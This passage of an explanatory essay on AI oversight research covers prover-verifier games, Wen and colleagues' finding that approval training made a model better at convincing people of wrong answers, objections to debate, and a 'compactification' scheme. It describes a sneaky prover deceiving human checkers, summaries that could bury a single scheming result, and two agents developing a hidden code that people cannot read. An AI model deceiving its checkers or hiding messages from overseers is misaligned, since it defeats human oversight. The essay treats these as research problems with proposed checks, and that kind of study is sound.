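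People got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as training continued, so the game also produced a model that was good at deceiving them. Ordinary training can do this by accident. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human approval made a model more convincing without making it better at its tasks. People who had three to ten minutes to check its answers accepted wrong ones more often than they did before the training, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

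The helpful prover was different because its reward depended on whether its solution was correct. Kirchner's team could reward correctness because they knew the answers. If developers reward an AI for alignment proposals that reviewers find clear, and nobody knows which proposals are sound, their setup is much closer to the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Training for checkability on problems with known answers would be safer, but it again relies on the training generalising to alignment proposals.

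### Putting the pieces back together

Bowkis and colleagues have two objections to relying on debate and similar methods for an overall safety assessment. One of those colleagues, Irving, is an inventor of debate.

The first is that breaking up a question can leave pieces that are still hard to judge. Their example is the question of how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Experts could disagree about this, and a wrong answer could invalidate any assessment that relied on the experiment. They accept that breaking up the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

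The second objection is that existing methods have no good way to recombine the answers when they are correlated probabilities. In the debate about a column of figures, the judge adds up the parts. Suppose instead that a safety assessment needs ten claims to be true, and debates correctly establish that each has a 90% chance. The chance that all ten are true still depends on how the claims are correlated. It is 35% if they are independent, 90% if they all depend on the same assumption and fail together, and could be as low as 0% if they tend to fail separately.

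Debaters could argue about the correlations too. If two claims share an assumption, the opponent has a reason to point it out, and the judge may find it easy to confirm. This should help unless neither debater can identify the dependence, which is also when obfuscated arguments succeed.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on questions that only experts can judge. Researchers could give non-experts pieces of evidence that depend on each other in complicated ways, then see whether a method brings the non-experts' answers closer to the experts'.

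### Compressing a body of research

Recombination is also easier when there is less to combine. Bowkis and colleagues propose compactification, in which an AI agent periodically writes a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found. To score the new papers, a second agent reads only them and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. Developers could train the first agent to raise this score, and people would then have a handful of papers to check instead of thousands.

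This is more ambitious than picking the ten best papers, because a new experiment could settle a question on which a hundred old ones gave only weak evidence. But the score rewards agreement with the original research, which might be wrong. If all the old papers relied on the same false theory, a short paper stating that theory would predict their conclusions very well.

The score could also hide the most important result. Suppose 499 of 500 experiments found no sign of scheming and one found clear signs of it. A summary that called every experiment reassuring would let the second agent correctly predict 99.8% of the conclusions. Developers could reduce this problem by giving much more weight to alarming results, as long as someone had recognised which results were alarming.

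The two agents might also develop a code, like the reporters in the contest that hid messages in their phrasing. The papers would then inform the second agent but not people. Developers could check for this by asking human experts to make the same predictions from the same papers. If the experts did far worse than the agent, that would suggest the papers contained something people couldn't read.
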